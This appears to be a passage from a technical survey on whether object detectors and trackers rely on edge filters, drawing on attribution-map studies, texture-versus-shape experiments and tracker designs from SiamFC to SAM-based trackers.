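Before deep learning, many object detectors used Haar-like filters, which add up the pixels in some rectangles and subtract those in others. An added rectangle next to a subtracted one makes a crude edge filter. In an early experiment, *Generalized Haar Filter based Deep Networks for Real-Time Object Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2016) restricted a vehicle detector to similar filters. Every 3×3 kernel slice was a pattern of +1 and −1 weights multiplied by one trained number.

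There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, or 256 if a pattern and its negative count as one. After a first round of training, the network used a few of these far more often than the rest. The researchers kept the 32 most common patterns and retrained the network with only those. Each slice then needed 5 bytes of storage instead of 36.

Accuracy also improved. The classification error fell from 14.7 to 9.5 percent in the smallest of four networks and from 5.4 to 4.2 percent in the most accurate one. The squared error in the positions of the box sides fell from 5.19 to 4.33 in the smallest network and from 3.22 to 2.32 in the most accurate one. Errors on the training images were slightly higher with the restricted filters, so the researchers attribute the improvement to less overfitting. This fits the results with fixed filters on small datasets.

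These filters are not strictly edge filters. Nine weights of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero, so each filter responds to a patch of uniform grey, unlike a Sobel filter. The experiment shows that a detector can place boxes accurately with a small set of crude spatial patterns. However, the task was easier than the one most current detectors face, because the network received windows of 48 by 48 pixels that a separate program had chosen using the geometry of the road.

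### Adding an edge branch to a detector

A designer can also keep the learned filters and add a parallel branch of fixed Sobel filters, whose output joins the ordinary feature maps. If the detector then becomes more accurate, the gain alone does not establish that the plain version had no edge detection.

Besides freezing the 16 edge filters in their flower experiments, Linse and colleagues tried letting training change them, and accuracy was 80.1 percent. When the 16 trainable filters started from random values, accuracy was only 74.5 percent. Both networks could represent exactly the same filters, so the edge filters helped by giving training a better starting point, not by adding capacity. The 2,040 images were evidently too few to make up for a poor start. A Sobel branch could help a detector in the same way, and the benefit might disappear with a larger dataset or a pretrained backbone.

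The Sobel branch could also help for reasons unrelated to edges, because it adds channels and usually some trainable weights to merge them with the others. A designer could check this by training the detector with a branch of the same size made of frozen random filters, and again with one whose filters start random but remain trainable. If all three branches bring the same gain, the Sobel weights are not responsible for it.

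Switching the branch off after training would not answer the question either, because the later layers have adapted to its output. If adding the branch does not improve detection, the learned filters may already supply the same information, or that information may help little with detection.

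## Which parts of an image a detector uses

Researchers have traced individual predictions back to the pixels to find out which parts of an image a detector's boxes depend on. This is direct evidence about detectors, unlike most of the evidence so far.

### Three ways to trace a prediction

Attention maps are available for detectors with transformer layers. In DETR, each prediction uses attention weights to collect information from a grid of backbone features, and an attention map shows these weights over the image.

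A gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change an output. If making a pixel one level brighter moves the right side of a predicted box by 0.02 pixels, the gradient for that pixel is 0.02. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels.

The third method covers or alters part of the image and runs the detector again. D-RISE, for example, applies thousands of random masks and records which ones change the prediction. It works on any detector but is slow. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) reports that D-RISE takes about three minutes per image with 5,000 masks, compared with 2 milliseconds per prediction for the paper's own gradient method. Covering part of the image with a grey rectangle can also give misleading results, because the rectangle adds four sharp edges to the image.

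### Attention and gradients in DETR and Deformable DETR

Carion and colleagues found that attention in DETR's decoder, the part that produces the predictions, falls mostly on the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. Based on example images, they hypothesize that the earlier encoder layers have already separated the objects, so the decoder can find the class and box from the extremities alone. The pattern comes from training, since attention is spread almost evenly over the image at the start of training.

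Deformable DETR is a faster-training successor to DETR in which each prediction reads a few sampled positions instead of the whole grid. In *Deformable DETR*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020) calculated gradients for five of the model's outputs: the horizontal and vertical positions of the box's centre, the box's width and height, and the class score. The horizontal position and width depended mainly on pixels at the object's left and right boundaries, and the vertical position and height on pixels at the top and bottom. The class score also depended on pixels inside the object. The decoder's attention covered the whole object, so decoder attention does not concentrate on extremities in all detectors of this family.

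Part of the gradient result follows from geometry. If an object's left side moves from 100 to 90 while its right side stays at 180, its centre moves from 140 to 135 and its width grows from 80 to 90. Any detector that places boxes accurately must therefore respond when either side moves. The maps confirm that Deformable DETR does this, but they don't show how it finds the sides.

### Separate maps for each side of a box

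ODAM, Zhao and Chan's method, produces a heat map for any single output Y, such as the class score or the position of one side. It uses the feature maps Aₖ from a layer inside the detector:

H = ReLU(Σₖ smooth(∂Y/∂Aₖ) · Aₖ)

At each position, the program multiplies every feature by its smoothed gradient and adds up the results. A feature with a value of 2 and a gradient of 3 adds 6 to the sum, and an inactive feature adds nothing.

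Zhao and Chan compared ODAM maps with DETR's own attention. For a zebra, the decoder's attention marked all the extremities at once, so it could not show which of them mattered for a particular side of the box. The ODAM map for the right side of the box highlighted the right-hand parts of the animal.

They also applied the method to Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. In the examples they examined, class scores depended mostly on the centre of the object, while box positions depended mostly on its outer parts. DETR relied more on extremities than the convolutional detectors did. The detectors also used different parts of the same person or dog, even when all of them gave high confidence scores.

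FCOS misplaced the right side of the box in two detections of a surfboard. According to the maps, one error came from a person's leg and the other from the horizon. The horizon is a clear edge but not part of the surfboard's boundary, so the second error would be expected if the detector sometimes follows the wrong edge.

### The YOLOv4 visualisations

Limberg, Melnik and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, made similar maps for YOLOv4 by multiplying features by their gradients. Individual maps were noisy, so they averaged the maps for 15 images, each with a person in the same grid cell. The maps for horizontal position and width spread sideways, and those for vertical position and height spread up and down. The maps for class and confidence were concentrated near the centre.

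This agrees with the Deformable DETR result, although the two detectors have very different designs. But the maps divide a 416 by 416 pixel image into 13 by 13 cells, each 32 pixels wide. At this resolution, an average over 15 people of different shapes can show that the outer parts of a person matter, but not whether the detector uses the outline itself.

In a later version of the paper, Limberg and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until YOLOv4 reported an object of a chosen class, position and size. The resulting images contained recognisable objects at the chosen positions, and the team could vary the objects' height. This confirms that the outputs depend on the right region, but it doesn't isolate the role of edges either.

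All these detectors date from 2020 or earlier. Newer ones such as RF-DETR descend from DETR but may not share its attention patterns, since those patterns differ between DETR and Deformable DETR.

### What attention and gradient maps cannot prove

Zhao and Chan point out that a high attention weight does not guarantee that a feature affects the output. In one of their examples, DETR's encoder attended to the surroundings of a remote control, but the ODAM map showed that the class score used less of this context. Attention also applies to features, not pixels. DETR's standard feature grid has one position for every 32 pixels along each axis, and each feature draws on a larger area.

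Gradients measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose a class score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the evidence for a dog. At z = 6 the score is 0.998 and its gradient is only 0.002, so the dog would hardly appear on a gradient map, even though removing the evidence (setting z to 0) would reduce the score to 0.5.

A map that looks like an outline can also be misleading. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that the output of an ordinary edge detector can resemble an explanation of a network's prediction, even though it is computed without the network. Zhao and Chan therefore repeated their own method on a detector with random weights. The maps changed completely, so they depend on what the detector has learned.

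Zhao and Chan also tested their maps by altering images. They replaced pixels with random values, starting with those the map ranked most important, and recorded the detector's average confidence as they did so. A lower average means the map better identified the pixels that mattered to the detector. ODAM scored 72.7, D-RISE 73.4 and Grad-CAM, a method designed for classifiers, 92.8. This supports the maps for confidence scores, but the maps for box positions have less support because the test did not measure how far the sides of the boxes moved.

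### From object boundary to edge

Even a perfect map of the important pixels would not show what the detector computes from them. Using an object's boundary to place a box, for example, is different from computing local brightness edges.

Suppose a zebra's stripes differ by 150 brightness levels, while its pale hindquarters differ from the dry grass by 20. The Sobel filter gives 600 at a stripe edge and 80 at the outline, so a program with a threshold of 100 would keep the stripe edges and discard the outline. To place the box correctly, a detector has to use the weaker edge over the stronger ones, and in other images it has to ignore the edges of shadows. This requires information about texture, colour or the kind of object present, much as the boundary units in InceptionV1 combine several cues.

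*Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (2015), an influential paper, trained a network to find edges and object boundaries as people mark them, using features from several depths. In the paper's example image, Canny's method gave disconnected edges that shifted when the amount of blur changed, while the network's output was more consistent.

A detector could also depend on boundary pixels without using any edge filter. For example, a simple program could measure the width of an orange ball on a green lawn by dividing a row of pixels into patches 16 pixels wide. It would score each patch from 0 to 1 for how orange its average colour is, then add up the scores and multiply by 16.

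| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Relative sensitivity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The scores add up to 3.49, which gives a width of about 56 pixels. If each score is an S-shaped function of the colour, like the class score above, its sensitivity to a small change in colour is s(1 − s). This is about 25 times higher in patch 5, which contains both ball and grass, than in the other patches. A gradient map would therefore highlight the right-hand boundary, even though the program only averages colours and applies a soft threshold.

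The same ambiguity applies to real detectors, although they are more complicated. An experimenter could resolve it by blurring a narrow strip along an object's outline, measuring how far the box moves, and comparing that with the effect of blurring an equal area inside the object. The program above would give almost the same width after the outline was blurred, because the average colours would hardly change. A detector that relied on sharp edges should do worse. None of the studies of DETR, Deformable DETR, ODAM or YOLOv4 described here reports this test.

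### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Researchers also debate whether networks recognise objects by their outlines or by their texture, a debate that began with classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four classifiers 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 96 percent of people's answers, 22 percent of ResNet-50's, and between 17 and 43 percent of those from each of the other three classifiers.

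Geirhos and colleagues also tested classifiers and people on black silhouettes and Canny edge images. The classifiers did much worse on the silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on the edge images. A classical edge map is therefore a poor substitute for a photograph as input to these classifiers. But the classifiers weren't trained on such images, so the result doesn't show that they don't use edges in photographs.

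A preference for texture does not rule out edge detection either. The wrinkles in elephant skin are small changes in brightness, and an edge filter responds to them as it does to an outline. The experiment tests whether a classifier relies more on fine local patterns or on the overall arrangement of contours, and a classifier can compute both from the same first-layer filters.

The preference also depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for recognising the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified objects by shape 81 percent of the time. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every kind of image distortion except blur, and they suggest that its reliance on sharp edges may be one reason.

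### The 2025 re-examination

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with the cue-conflict experiments. The added texture also carried colour and pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger area. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

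*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection. Removing the conflicting texture from only the background raised the networks' shape scores, although the object's shape was unchanged. The paper also found that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images still relied on small, richly textured patches.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs, rather than putting different kinds in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3×3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up local parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.

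| Accuracy kept after changing | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

They conclude that these classifiers depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this dependence. Accuracy stayed high when the filter smoothed the areas between edges, which fits the idea that strong local edges carry much of the useful information.

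However, by the paper's own measures, shuffling removed more shape than bilateral filtering removed texture. On scales where an unaltered image scores 1, 6×6 shuffling left a shape score of 0.18, while bilateral filtering left a texture score of 0.52. This imbalance may explain some of the difference between 80 and 28 percent. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results.

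Texture still matters in some cases. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) reports that classifier accuracy on unaltered photographs can vary by up to 66 percent with the type of texture present. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes earlier work that found both expected associations between textures and objects, such as a waffle pattern with waffle irons, and unexpected ones, such as polka dots with shower curtains. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers of satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than classifiers of everyday photographs did.

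### Detectors with stylised training

Geirhos and colleagues also used their networks as backbones for Faster R-CNN and tested the resulting detectors on ordinary photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset. They scored detection with AP50, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5.

| Images used to train the backbone | ImageNet accuracy | Detection AP50 |
|---|---|---|
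| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 75.1 |

They attribute the improvement to shape, since boxes follow an object's overall outline. The results only partly support this. The backbone trained on repainted images alone relied heavily on shape but only matched the ordinary backbone at detection. However, it was much worse at classifying photographs, so its shape features may have made up for other weaknesses.

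The two better backbones were also trained on a larger and more varied set of images. Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that training on repainted images may improve robustness independently of any shape preference. AP50 is also not very sensitive to the exact position of the boundary, since a 10×10-pixel box that is 3 pixels too far to the right still counts as correct. The gain could therefore come from better recognition rather than better box placement.

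Results on industrial parts are also mixed. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024) reports that training Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOX to rely more on shape helped in most cases, as one might expect for parts with little texture. But on one dataset of metallic parts, RetinaNet's average precision fell by 7.91 percent.

### Detectors on drawings and edge images

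In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) took detectors trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on six other kinds of image with the same 80 object classes. The hardest were the 992 line drawings, which lack texture and colour. The table gives AP for photographs and three of the six other kinds.

| Detector | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 23.3 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
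| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 16.3 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 23.9 | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 26.2 | 15.1 | 10.5 |

DETR scored 21 percent as high on line drawings as on photographs, and Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 scored 26 percent as high. Line drawings have plenty of edges for a filter to detect, so edges alone were evidently not enough for these detectors to work well. DETR's attention to extremities did not help it on the drawings.

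The drop in AP does not measure how much the detectors depend on texture. The drawings are new pictures, not altered versions of the photographs, so their shapes may be simplified or distorted. A pen line also has two edges of opposite polarity close together, while an object's boundary in a photograph often has only one. Cartoons keep colour but still caused large drops, so unfamiliar style probably accounts for part of the loss. AP also scores classification and localization together, so a well-placed box with the wrong class counts as an error.

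The choice of backbone made the most difference. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 with PVTv2, a transformer backbone, raised the detector's average over all six kinds of image from 16.4 to 24.9. Changing later parts of the detector while keeping ResNet-50 gave averages between 15.1 and 18.6. Mao and colleagues also found that large models pretrained on images paired with text were much more robust, so detectors do not inevitably perform poorly on unfamiliar images.

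Training on edge images avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. *Enhancing Transparent Object Pose Estimation* (2025) did this for transparent objects, using Canny's method to make the edge images. Edge information improved the estimates of the objects' position and orientation, but detection worked better with the original images than with either of two edge-only versions. The training set had only 400 images per object, so a larger one might narrow the gap. A Canny map also discards colour and the polarity and strength of each edge, any of which could help a detector that uses edges.

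## Evidence from inside trackers

Researchers have directly tested how single-target trackers compare the target's stored appearance with the current frame, but they have done much less work on the filters that supply the features.

### SiamFC and cross-correlation

*Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) introduced SiamFC, a tracker called Siamese because it processes two images with the same network. The first is a 127×127-pixel crop around the target in the opening frame, and the second is a 255×255-pixel search area around the target's last known position. The network turns the crop into a 6×6 grid of features and the search area into a 22×22 grid, both with 128 channels. The tracker then slides the small grid over the large one and, at each position, adds up the products of overlapping values. This operation, called cross-correlation,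 gives a 17×17 score map, and the highest score marks the target's new position.

Suppose there are only two channels and one row. The target covers two positions, with features (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the search area has six:

(0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0)

The five placements score 0, 0, 3, 13 and 0. The highest score is one step right of the centre, and neighbouring positions in SiamFC's grid are 8 pixels apart, so the target has moved 8 pixels to the right in the search area.

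This is template matching on learned features. *High-Performance Transformer Tracking* (2022) describes the target's features as a convolution kernel. The kernel is computed from the video using filters learned in training. SiamFC doesn't normalise the score, a weakness it shares with raw template matching, so a patch with features (5, 0) and (0, 3) would score 21 and beat the exact match. Training has to make such patches rare by rewarding high scores near the target and low scores elsewhere.

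### When a tracker ignores its template

A network built for template matching does not necessarily rely on it. *An Analysis of Object Representations in Deep Visual Trackers* (Goroshin, Tompson and Dwibedi, 2020) reports that a Siamese tracker given a random patch from the first frame instead of the target still followed the right object in the vast majority of frames. The search area is centred on the target's last position, so the tracker can often succeed by choosing the most conspicuous object near the middle.

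Using the wrong template made tracking worse. On the VOT2018 benchmark, the tracker's failure score, which counts failures weighted by video length, was 38.5 with random patches as templates, compared with 17.7 for the best version with correct templates. The benchmark restarts a tracker on the correct object after each failure, so ignoring the template does less harm than it would in ordinary use.

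In another test, Goroshin and colleagues shifted the template crop away from the target. For small shifts, the predicted box moved by the same fraction, so the network was using the template to determine where the object ended. Once the shift reached about half the box's width, the network began to ignore the template, and its accuracy partly recovered.

Also training the tracker to find the target in whole frames, where it could not rely on the target being central, reduced the failure score from 26.6 to 17.7. How much a tracker matches templates therefore depends on its training as well as its design. The experiments did not test whether edges help make the central object stand out.

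### A correlation filter inside the network

Many fast trackers of the early 2010s used correlation filters. Instead of taking the target itself as the template, this method calculates a template that gives a high score on the target and low scores on shifted copies of it. It chooses the template w that minimises

Σᵤ (w · xᵤ − yᵤ)² + λ‖w‖²

where xᵤ is the target shifted by u, yᵤ is the desired score for that shift, and λ limits the size of the weights.

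For example, a target might have the values 2, 1, 0, with shifted values wrapping around. Using the target as its own template gives a score of 5 in the correct position and 2 in each of the other two. The template 4, 1, −2 gives 9 in the correct position and 0 in the others, because its negative weight penalises brightness where the target is dark. More generally, a correlation filter reduces the influence of the target's strongest frequencies, much as whitening does, so fine detail counts for more in the match.

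Valmadre, Bertinetto and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end representation learning for Correlation Filter based tracking*, put this calculation inside a Siamese network called CFNet. They worked out its gradients so that training could adapt the convolutional filters to it. Adding the correlation filter raised accuracy by 31 percent when one convolutional layer came before it and by 13 percent when two did. With three to five layers, it made little difference.

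The one-layer CFNet is close to a classical tracker with learned filters. On OTB-100, a benchmark of 100 videos, its overlap score was 53.6, compared with 58.8 for a five-layer Siamese network with over 100 times as many parameters. Valmadre and colleagues suggest that the correlation filter becomes redundant, or even too restrictive, when a network has enough capacity and training data. The deeper networks may have learned something equivalent to the filter, but this can't be determined from accuracy figures.

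Results from classifiers may not extend to trackers. In the same paper, features from an ImageNet classifier worked significantly worse with the correlation filter than features trained for tracking. This was especially true of features from the classifier's deeper layers, which tend to be less sensitive to position.

### Early layers for position, late layers for identity

*Robust Visual Tracking via Hierarchical Convolutional Features* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2017) extends a tracker they introduced in 2015. The tracker takes features from the last three of the five blocks of layers in VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and runs a correlation filter on each block's features. The fifth block gives a rough position that is robust to changes in the target's appearance, and the fourth and third refine it.

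They illustrated the difference with an artificial image containing a single step edge. The third block's features changed sharply at the edge, while the fifth block's changed gradually. Much of this is due to resolution, since the third block has one position for every 4 pixels along each axis and the fifth has one for every 16.

This is weaker evidence for edge detection than it may appear, because the "early" features come from the eighth convolutional layer, well beyond the first-layer filters. When Ma and colleagues tried one block at a time, deeper blocks tracked better, and the first two did poorly. Adding the third block to the fourth and fifth improved tracking only slightly. *Multiple Convolutional Features in Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (2021) also reports that features from earlier layers help Siamese trackers. Both results show that fine spatial detail is useful, but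 they do not isolate edges from other detail.

The 2017 version also uses EdgeBox, which proposes object boxes from the edges in an image, to adjust its estimate of the target's size and to find the target again after a failure. A separate correlation filter scores these boxes using histograms of brightness and image gradients. So some deep trackers did keep classical edge processing alongside the network.

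### From cross-correlation to attention

TransT, the tracker presented in *Transformer Tracking* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2021), replaces cross-correlation with attention. It compares each position in the search area with every position in the template by a sum of products, divided by the square root of the number of channels. Softmax turns the results into weights, and the search position receives a weighted average of the template's features.

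This example uses the same template as before, with features (3, 0) and (0, 2), and leaves out the learned transformations that normally come first. For a search position with features (3, 0), 99.8 percent of the attention weight goes to the first template position. For a position with (0, 2), 94 percent goes to the second. For a background position with (0, 0), each gets 50 percent, because softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing matches. Later layers therefore have to determine whether the target is present.

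Attention still uses the sum of products from template matching, but it doesn't require the parts of the target to keep a fixed arrangement. If the two halves of the target swap places, the cross-correlation score at that position falls from 13 to 0, while attention based on these features alone still matches each half. TransT adds positional information to the features, so it can learn how much the arrangement matters.

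Chen and colleagues found that replacing the attention between template and search area with cross-correlation lowered their tracker's score on LaSOT, a benchmark of long videos, from 64.9 to 57.7. Removing the attention within each image as well lowered it to 47.7. Cross-correlation therefore still worked fairly well, provided that attention had first improved the features.

They also published attention maps for one video clip of ants. In the deeper layers, attention between the images concentrated on the target's boundary, and they suggest that the template features come to store boundary information for placing the box. This resembles the results for DETR and, for the same reasons, does not show that the tracker detects edges. One clip also can't establish a general pattern.

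Later "one-stream" trackers put template and search patches into the same transformer from the start, so feature extraction and matching happen together. If attention between them is unrestricted, background patches can contaminate the template's features, so *Context-Aware Token Pruning and Discriminative Selective Attention for Transformer Tracking* (2025) blocks some attention between the template and the search area.

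### Trackers built on SAM 2 and SAM 3

Most leading trackers now build on Meta's SAM models. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 percent of the entries in the 2026 VOTS tracking challenge derived from this family. SAM 2 keeps seven frames in memory: the one in which the user marked the target and the six most recent. It uses attention to compare each new frame's features with this memory, and a decoder then predicts the target's mask.

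*Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Alansari, Naseer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift away from rigid template matching. That fits the overall design, since the memory changes as the object does and includes the predicted masks. But the attention still scores stored features against current ones by summing products, so the basic comparison is much the same as in TransT.

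Trackers often use thresholds to decide which frames to keep in memory. SAM 3 generally keeps only frames in which it detects the target with high confidence. SAMURAI, a tracker based on SAM 2, keeps a frame only if its scores for mask quality, object presence and agreement with a Kalman filter's prediction all pass their thresholds.

SAM3RL replaces SAM 3's memory rule, an explicit threshold, with a small trained network that chooses which frame to discard. It leaves the filters and the matching unchanged. Training rewards the network when the tracker's masks or boxes overlap well with the labelled ones. Čížek and colleagues report better results than SAM 3 on 11 of 12 benchmarks, and the best results of any compared method on 10.

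None of these changes adds an edge filter. Before training SAM 3's tracker, Carion and colleagues also froze the backbone it shares with the detector. Any edge-like filters in that backbone are therefore the same for both tasks, and training the tracker did not shape them.

### Filters that respond to moving edges

SiamFC, TransT and the SAM trackers compute the early features of each image separately, so their first filters can't detect motion, but those of a network that takes two frames at once can. Suppose a filter has the weights −1, 1, 0 for a row in the first frame and 0, −1, 1 for the same row in the second. If the row changes from 10, 90, 90 to 10, 10, 90, the edge has moved one pixel to the right, and the response is 80 + 80 = 160. If the edge stays still, the response is 80. With a bias of −100, a ReLU passes the moving edge and removes the still one. But a still edge with twice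 the contrast also gives 160, so later units would have to compare the responses of several such filters.

Networks that estimate optical flow, the apparent motion at each point in an image, learn filters of roughly this kind. De Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020), in *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, tested FlowNetS, which takes two consecutive frames as input. They showed it moving striped waves and compared each unit's responses with those of a Gabor filter extended over time. In the deepest layer of the encoder, 592 of 1,024 units responded, and the Gabor model fitted most of them well.

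Some units that preferred edges responded to both polarities, which a single Gabor filter followed by a ReLU would not do. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to detect motion regardless of polarity. Other units responded more to expansion or rotation than to movement in a straight line.

The clearest motion filters were in the deeper layers tested, where the average fitting error was 1.4 to 1.7, compared with 4.7 in the first layer and 3.4 in the second. The first two layers therefore seem less selective for motion. In SpyNet, a different flow network, the developers found that the first-layer filters looked like Gabor filters.

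These are the most direct tests of edge and motion responses in a task close to tracking. Their results do not easily apply to the leading trackers, which handle motion mainly through the search position, the memory or separate code.

### What interpretability studies of trackers have found

The few studies that look inside trackers have mostly examined objects and positions. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) compared TCOW, a transformer trained for tracking, with three other video models. In all four, early layers mainly encoded position in space and time, middle layers followed objects, and deep layers represented more detailed events such as one object hiding another. The method searches for concepts that occupy connected regions of a video, so it could easily miss an edge filter.

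Matching can also appear without any training for tracking. *Denoise to Track* (2025) examined a video-generating transformer and sorted its attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer, by function. Some heads link patches with similar content, others link neighbouring patches, and "matching" heads link a patch to the corresponding patch in another frame. These roles stayed the same across videos, and selected heads could track points without further training. This is good evidence that the model learned matching, since nobody designed those heads to follow objects.

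No published study appears to have tested the early units of a standard tracker for edge responses, as researchers have done for InceptionV1 and VGG-16. The evidence for edge filters in trackers comes mainly from their backbones. It is strongest for Ma and colleagues' tracker, which uses VGG-19's filters unchanged. TransT starts with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trains it at a tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the tracker, so its early filters probably change little.

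SiamFC is a better test of whether tracking itself produces edge filters, because its training started from random weights. The video frames it was trained on have much the same statistics as photographs, so similar filters seem likely. Its first-layer kernels match AlexNet's in number and size, so anyone with the trained weights could display them and compare the two sets.
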